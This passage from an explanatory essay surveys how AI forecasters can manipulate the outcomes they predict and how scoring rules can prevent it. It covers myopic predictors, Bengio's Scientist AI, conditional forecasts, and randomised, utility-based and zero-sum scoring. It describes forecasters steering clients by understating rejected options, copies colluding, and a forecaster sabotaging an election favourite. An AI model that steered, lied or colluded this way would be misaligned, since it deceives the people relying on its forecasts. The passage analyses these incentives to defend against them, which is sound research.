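Erasures are meant to control a system that pursues reward. Other researchers hope to train predictors that have no goals for the world. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider myopic predictors, which always give the best prediction available, even if a worse one would make later predictions easier. Such a predictor would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. Hubinger and colleagues expect prediction to be the easiest goal to instil reliably, because it is so simple.

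Myopia doesn't rule out steering within a single forecast. On the tariff question alone, reporting 0.85 scores better than reporting 0.7, so a myopic predictor that trains on published forecasts could still learn to report 0.85. Erasures remove this reward but rely on the oracle being myopic, so a developer would want both. Neither helps with another danger that Hubinger and colleagues discuss, in which a model asked to predict some future text predicts the output of a hostile AI. An accurate prediction of that output scores well in an erasure and can do harm when people read it.

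#### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads Scientist AI, the most detailed attempt to design a predictor without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) divides the system into a world model, which proposes explanations of the data, and an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those explanations, weighted by plausibility. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the predictor "disinterested" because it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

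They want to achieve this through training. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its training score depends only on how close its forecasts are to the probabilities those data support. It may not be rewarded for anything that happens after it makes a public forecast, and the developers may not choose between versions by their accuracy in use. A company could not, for example, run several forecasters and keep the one with the best live record. Later outcomes can enter the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

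The training data also distinguish facts from claims. If a newspaper wrote that the tariffs would end, the data record that it wrote this, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This is meant to let the predictor learn from what people write without picking up their aims.

Instead of hiding answers, Bengio and colleagues would train the predictor to answer questions about the effects of its own forecasts. For the company, it would predict a profit of 6 if nobody publishes a forecast, 7.8 if someone publishes 6, and 10.5 if someone publishes 10.5. A separate program would then look for a forecast that would still be right after publication. If there are several, the program would choose between these fixed points by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm. Under that rule, it would choose a forecast of 10%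 over one of 90% for the bank run.

*AI Safety* (2026) describes the design as removing the predictor's incentives to manipulate people or gain influence. Bengio and colleagues prove a more conditional result, that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training scores, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

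Those two numbers are made up, and the paper argues that R and C are small but doesn't measure them. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions. That should rarely happen by chance, and nothing in the training rewards it. This argument is plausible for harms that require a long series of coordinated errors, which are the only harms the theorem covers. The theorem leaves out deliberate misuse, malicious prompts, honest mistakes due to too little data, and agents that other developers build on top of the predictor. It also covers only one predictor at a time, so it doesn't rule out the drift that can occur when two forecasters learn from each other's effects. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but don't yet have a finished algorithm for it.

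## Forecasts of what would follow from each decision

A counterfactual oracle forecasts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, but someone making a decision usually wants to know what will happen under each option. A conditional forecast gives a separate probability for each action the reader might take.

In the Covid example, publishing any forecast of an outbreak made that forecast wrong. A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outbreak as 0 with distancing and 1 without it, and both numbers remain correct whatever the officials do. The doctors in the cancer example also needed a conditional forecast.

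### What conditioning removes

Boeken and colleagues prove that an accurate conditional forecast is certain to exist if the forecast affects the event only through the actions it lists. They also prove that if the forecast can affect the event in any other way, some pattern of reactions would make every forecast wrong. For example, a newspaper's AI could forecast the chance of a bank run with and without a government guarantee of deposits. Depositors would read and react to both numbers, so the forecasts could affect whether a run happens whatever the government decides.

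When the listed actions are vague, a forecast can also affect the outcome it predicts. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants. If the forecast for one restaurant is poor, the professor may order something cheap there and have a poor meal. Asking about each dish separately would remove most of this influence but make the list much longer.

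The forecasts also have to describe the effects of an action, not what the choice of that action reveals about the situation. If surgeons operate mainly on the sickest patients, patients who have surgery may die at a higher rate than those who don't, even if surgery helps. A model trained on these patients' records could be well calibrated for both groups and still mislead a patient who is deciding whether to have the operation.

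### The incentive to lie about rejected options

People take only one action, so only one forecast can be scored. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 how a forecaster can exploit this. In their example, a client wants a good outcome, which has probability 0.5 under action 1 and 0.25 under action 2. The client takes whichever action has the higher forecast.

| Forecasts for actions 1 and 2 | Action taken | Chance of a good outcome | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
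|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 (honest) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.56 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.81 | 0.31 |

In the second row, the forecaster understates the probability for action 1, so the client takes action 2, whose outcome is easier to predict. Nobody finds out that the 0.2 was false, because nobody takes action 1. A client who checked the forecaster's record would find it perfectly calibrated. The forecaster could also get the client to take action 2 by overstating the probability for it, but that false number would count towards the score, so the forecaster wouldn't gain from the lie.

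A forecaster can expect better log and Brier scores on events whose probability is further from one half. With two actions, the forecaster therefore benefits from the worse choice whenever the two chances of success add up to less than 1, which includes every case in which both actions will probably fail.

A model could learn this lie much faster than it could learn the steering in the tariff example, where a learner needed about 6,000 questions per report to detect an advantage of 0.009 points. The advantage here is 0.13 points under the log score, so about 50 questions would be enough by the same standard, provided each report leads to its own decision. As with steering, training only on past decisions doesn't reward the lie.

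Othman and Sandholm proved that when a client uses only one forecaster and always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric score can strictly reward honesty about the best action without sometimes rewarding lies about the others. A symmetric score treats all outcomes alike, whichever the client prefers. The main remedies each drop one of these three conditions: the client sometimes chooses at random, rewards the forecaster more for outcomes the client prefers, or uses a second forecaster.

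Boeken and colleagues prove that an ordinary proper score can reward false forecasts for the action taken if there are no restrictions on how the client responds to forecasts. Suppose an investor can fund project A, which has a 50% chance of success, or project B, which has a 95% chance. The investor chooses B unless its forecast is above 0.9, which the investor considers too good to be true. An honest forecast of 0.95 for B therefore leads the investor to choose A, where the honest forecast of 0.5 has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecast of 0.89 for B leads the investor to choose B and improves the expected score to 0.05. The theorem also covers clients who choose at random, so randomness alone doesn't solve the problem.

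### Choosing at random

In 2011, Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, showed how to combine random choice with a different score. The client gives every action some chance, then divides the score by the probability of the action that the random draw selected. Suppose the client takes the action with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. If S₁ and S₂ are the expected scores of the two forecasts, the forecaster's expected reward is

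0.99 × S₁/0.99 + 0.01 × S₂/0.01 = S₁ + S₂.

This total is the same as if the client could take both actions and score both forecasts, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing the decision. In the example, the average score is −1.26 with honest forecasts and −1.48 if the forecaster reports 0.2 for action 1.

The drawback is that the client must be prepared to take every action, however bad. Chen and colleagues prove that otherwise no score can strictly reward honesty about all the actions. In their example, a manager who wants to hire the faster of two developers would have to risk hiring the slower one, which they call "simply not credible behavior". If the forecaster expects the manager to ignore an unwelcome draw, it again has a reason to lie. Nobody should make such a commitment when one of the actions would be catastrophic.

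Making bad actions rarer also raises the client's largest possible payment, which grows without limit as an action's chance shrinks. The score for a one-in-a-million action is multiplied by a million. If the client might owe $1 for an action before scaling and has a budget of $100, that action needs a chance of at least 1%. A developer who trains an AI system this way needs more data rather than a larger budget, since a one-in-a-million action comes up about once in a million decisions. Erasure events rely on the same arithmetic, but the only action they leave to chance is ignoring the forecast.

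The method also works for a decision market, in which traders bet on the results of each action and the client cancels the bets on actions not taken. With ordinary scores, traders gain when the client chooses an action whose results they can predict better than the market does. Suppose market prices give developers A and B a 60% and an 80% chance of finishing on time, and a trader believes the true chances are 70% and 80%. The trader agrees with the price for B, so it can earn money only by correcting the price for A, and only if the manager hires A. It therefore has a reason to push B's price below 70% so that the manager hires A. Dividing the score by the probability that the client takes the chosen action removes that reason for a trader who makes a single forecast. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) used scores of this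 kind in simulations where learning agents each held part of the information needed for a decision.

### Paying according to results

A client who can say which outcomes are good needs only one forecaster and no random choices. The client could add a 1-point bonus for a good outcome to the Brier score, as in the product-launch example. An honest forecast of p then scores p² on average. This is 0.25 if the client takes action 1 and 0.06 if the client takes action 2, so the forecaster does best when the client makes the better choice.

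Oesterheld and Conitzer work out the general form of such payments in *Decision Scoring Rules*. The forecaster recommends an action, and the client takes it. The forecaster holds shares that pay in proportion to the client's utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is, so the forecaster has a reason to recommend the best action.

The client can find out how good the forecaster expects the result to be by selling the forecaster shares at a rising price. Suppose one share pays $1 if the outcome is good, and the price rises steadily from $0 for the first small fraction of a share to $1 for the last. A forecaster that believes the chance is 0.5 keeps buying until the price reaches $0.50. It then owns half a share, which it bought for $0.125 and expects to be worth $0.25, so its expected profit is $0.125. If it recommended action 2 instead, it would buy a quarter of a share and expect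 a profit of about $0.03.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment can strictly reward honesty about the recommended action's expected utility, but not about anything else, such as the chance of a particular disaster or the spread of possible results, because rewarding accuracy about these would favour predictable actions. For example, suppose the best action leads to one of ten outcomes with equal probability, and a bad action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under a version of the Brier score whose maximum is 1, an honest forecaster expects to score 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

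Boeken and colleagues show that a client can reward a full forecast for the recommended action if the client knows that the actions' expected utilities differ by at least some minimum amount. The client pays the forecaster the utility of the outcome plus a small reward for accuracy. The range of that reward must be less than the minimum difference. In the example, the good outcome has a utility of 1, so the expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.25. Suppose the accuracy reward is 0.2 times 1 minus the Brier score. An honest forecaster then earns 0.65 on average, and one who understates action 1 earns 0.41. If the client raises the multiplier from 0.2 to 10, the honest forecaster earns 8.00 and the dishonest one earns 8.38. Raising the stake on accuracy can therefore make a forecaster less honest, even though the accuracy score is still proper for each forecast.

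Hudson objects that people often can't specify their utility, and that an outcome could change what they want or whether they can report it honestly. A client could judge only the outcome that occurs, instead of writing down a utility function in advance. But the forecaster would then benefit from anything that makes the client rate that outcome more highly, including deception.

Payments become harder to design with several experts. No expert may profit when the project fails, so the client can't let experts bet that the shares will lose value (short selling). The client also can't pay experts in proportion to how much they change the forecast, as a prediction market does, and may have to pay some who add nothing useful. Deciding how much to pay for research is also hard when the client can't observe what it costs. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and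 Conitzer look for the payment scheme that minimises how far the client could fall short of the ideal result.

### Decisions that come up many times

For repeated decisions, the client can base the score on the forecasts' error alone. "Forecasts that change the events they predict" described how to do this for 100 loan applicants who all get the same forecast. For conditional forecasts, Boeken and colleagues group the cases by the action taken and calculate the error in each group. In the two-action example, honest forecasts and the profitable lie both have an expected error of zero, because the forecast for the action taken is accurate either way. The forecaster therefore no longer gains by lying, but still has no incentive to be honest about the rejected action.

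Conditional forecasts can also make retraining more reliable. In the bank example, retraining moved an ordinary forecast gradually towards 10% or 90%, depending on where it started. A conditional forecast can become accurate after a single round of retraining with enough data, because publishing it doesn't change what follows from each action. This requires that every action still has some chance of being taken, and that the forecast affects the outcome only through the listed actions. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that the second condition may be hard to justify in practice.

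### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson keeps a symmetric score and lets the client take the best action every time, but uses two or more forecasters. Each one's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others:

Rᵢ = s(pᵢ, o) − average of s(pⱼ, o) over all other forecasters j.

Here pᵢ is forecaster i's forecast for the action taken, o is the outcome, and s is a symmetric, strictly proper score such as the log score. The rewards always add up to zero. The client follows an optimistic rule, believing the most favourable forecast for each action and then taking the action that looks best.

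The table shows the expected log scores in the two-action example if forecaster 2 is honest.

| Forecaster 1's reports for actions 1 and 2 | Action taken | Forecaster 1's score | Forecaster 2's score | Forecaster 1's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 (honest) | 1 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | 1 | −0.92 | −0.69 | −0.22 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 2 | −0.81 | −0.56 | −0.25 |

Understating action 1's probability no longer changes the decision, because the client believes forecaster 2's 0.5. Even if forecaster 1 got the client to take action 2, it would gain nothing from the more predictable outcome. An honest forecaster's score would rise from −0.69 to −0.56, but so would its rival's, and the two increases would cancel.

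Hudson's proof concerns equilibria, in which no forecaster can gain by changing only its own reports. A forecaster that is honest about every action never expects a negative reward, because no other forecast can beat an honest one on average. Since the rewards add up to zero, every forecaster's expected reward in equilibrium is zero.

If a forecaster makes some action look better than the best action really is, the client takes an action whose forecast is exaggerated, and a rival can profit by forecasting that action honestly. If every forecaster understates the best action, any one of them can report its true prospects, which leads the client to take it, and profit from the others' errors. Neither situation is an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the client takes the best action and all the forecasts for that action are honest.

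Forecasts for rejected actions can still be wrong, but not wildly wrong. If a forecaster gives a very inaccurate forecast for a rejected action, a rival can describe that action as slightly better than it is, get the client to take it, and win by being more accurate. A client willing to choose at random among several acceptable actions can get honest forecasts for all of them without risking a catastrophic action.

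The optimistic rule matters when there are many forecasters. Suppose ten forecasters all report 0.05 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2, and the client uses the averages. If one forecaster switched to reporting 1 and 0, the averages would change only to 0.145 and 0.225, and the client would still take action 2. No forecaster could therefore gain by correcting the error alone. The optimistic rule avoids this problem because the client would act on a single honest report of 0.5 for action 1. Picking a forecaster at random and following its forecasts also avoids it. With only two forecasters, averaging works too if the client maximises expected utility.

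Hudson also proves that zero-sum scores are the only symmetric scores with this property, apart from changes that make no difference in equilibrium. The theorem doesn't cover payments proportional to utility, because they aren't symmetric. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest conditional forecasts are very unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to design them.

The client can search a long list of actions without getting a forecast for each one. The client splits the list in half, asks what would happen if the search continued within each half, and repeats the process in the half with the better forecast. With 1,000 actions, this takes about ten comparisons. A separate forecaster could shorten the search further by predicting which action the client will end up choosing. The client would then compare that action with all the others as a group.

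#### When forecasters know different things

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose forecaster 1 knows them, but forecaster 2 knows nothing and always reports 0.5. Forecaster 2's log score is then always −0.69, so subtracting it from forecaster 1's score adds the same amount whatever happens. If the client averages the forecasts, forecaster 1 can report 0.2 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2, which makes the averages 0.35 and 0.375. The client then takes action 2, and forecaster 1 expects a reward of 0.13, compared with zero for reporting honestly.

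Two forecasters that are copies of the same model would have the same information. Two different models with similar abilities might also have similar enough information that neither could easily guess where it had the advantage. However, models from different developers, or models that search for different evidence, tend to have different information, and these differences are also reasons to consult more than one model.

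#### Collusion

Forecasters can't raise their total reward by colluding, because that total is always zero. A group also can't profit at the expense of honest outsiders, because the group's total reward is the negative of the outsiders' total, and honest outsiders never expect a loss.

Collusion becomes a problem if the forecasters care about the decision itself, like the division head in Boutilier's example. If both want the client to take action 2, they can each report 0.2 for action 1 and still expect a reward of zero, the same as if they had both reported honestly. Either could earn 0.22 by breaking the agreement and reporting 0.5, so the agreement would be unstable between real competitors.

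Two copies of one AI model may not compete in this way. If each copy assumes that the other will always match its forecast, it expects a reward of zero whatever it reports and has no incentive to be honest. Using copies helps with the problem of different information but may make collusion easier. The developer can reduce this risk in training by treating the other copy's forecast as fixed when updating the model.

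Zero-sum scoring also doesn't stop a forecaster from manipulating events that it can act on directly. If its rivals all expect one candidate to win an election, it could forecast a victory for the opponent and then sabotage the favourite.

#### Hudson's simulation

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in an artificial world with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random weights determined the true probabilities. A simulated client with random preferences usually took the actions that looked best but had some chance of taking any action. Hudson trained the forecasting models on the log score, using an algorithm that accounted for how each forecast affected the client's decision, so training directly rewarded steering that decision.

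Models without zero-sum scoring became more accurate than the zero-sum models at forecasting the results of actions the client took. But their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the client's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the client's utility kept rising.

The errors made each other worse. When a forecast for some action was inaccurate, training pushed the model to steer the client away from that action and discouraged corrections that would have made the client more likely to take it. This happened even though every action had some chance of being chosen, which fits the theorem that randomness alone isn't enough unless the score also changes.

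The experimenter trained the zero-sum models in two ways, with similar results. In the first, the model competed against an identical copy of itself. In the second, randomly switching off parts of the network made the model produce two different forecasts. The second method is only a mild test of what happens when forecasters disagree, because both forecasts came from a single trained model.

A second experiment began with models that had already learned to steer. Competing against an identical copy reduced the steering about as much as removing the reward for it, a method similar to training only on past data. Competition between two different forecasts reduced it faster and further, perhaps because the client tried a wider range of actions during training. The results didn't change much when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, added more forecasters or first trained the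 models on past data.

These experiments show that zero-sum scoring can work when the training algorithm can calculate exactly how each forecast changes the decision. Developers of real forecasting systems rarely know those effects exactly, and their models may have different information. Hudson suggests testing the method on real-world data and extending the theory to forecasters with different information.
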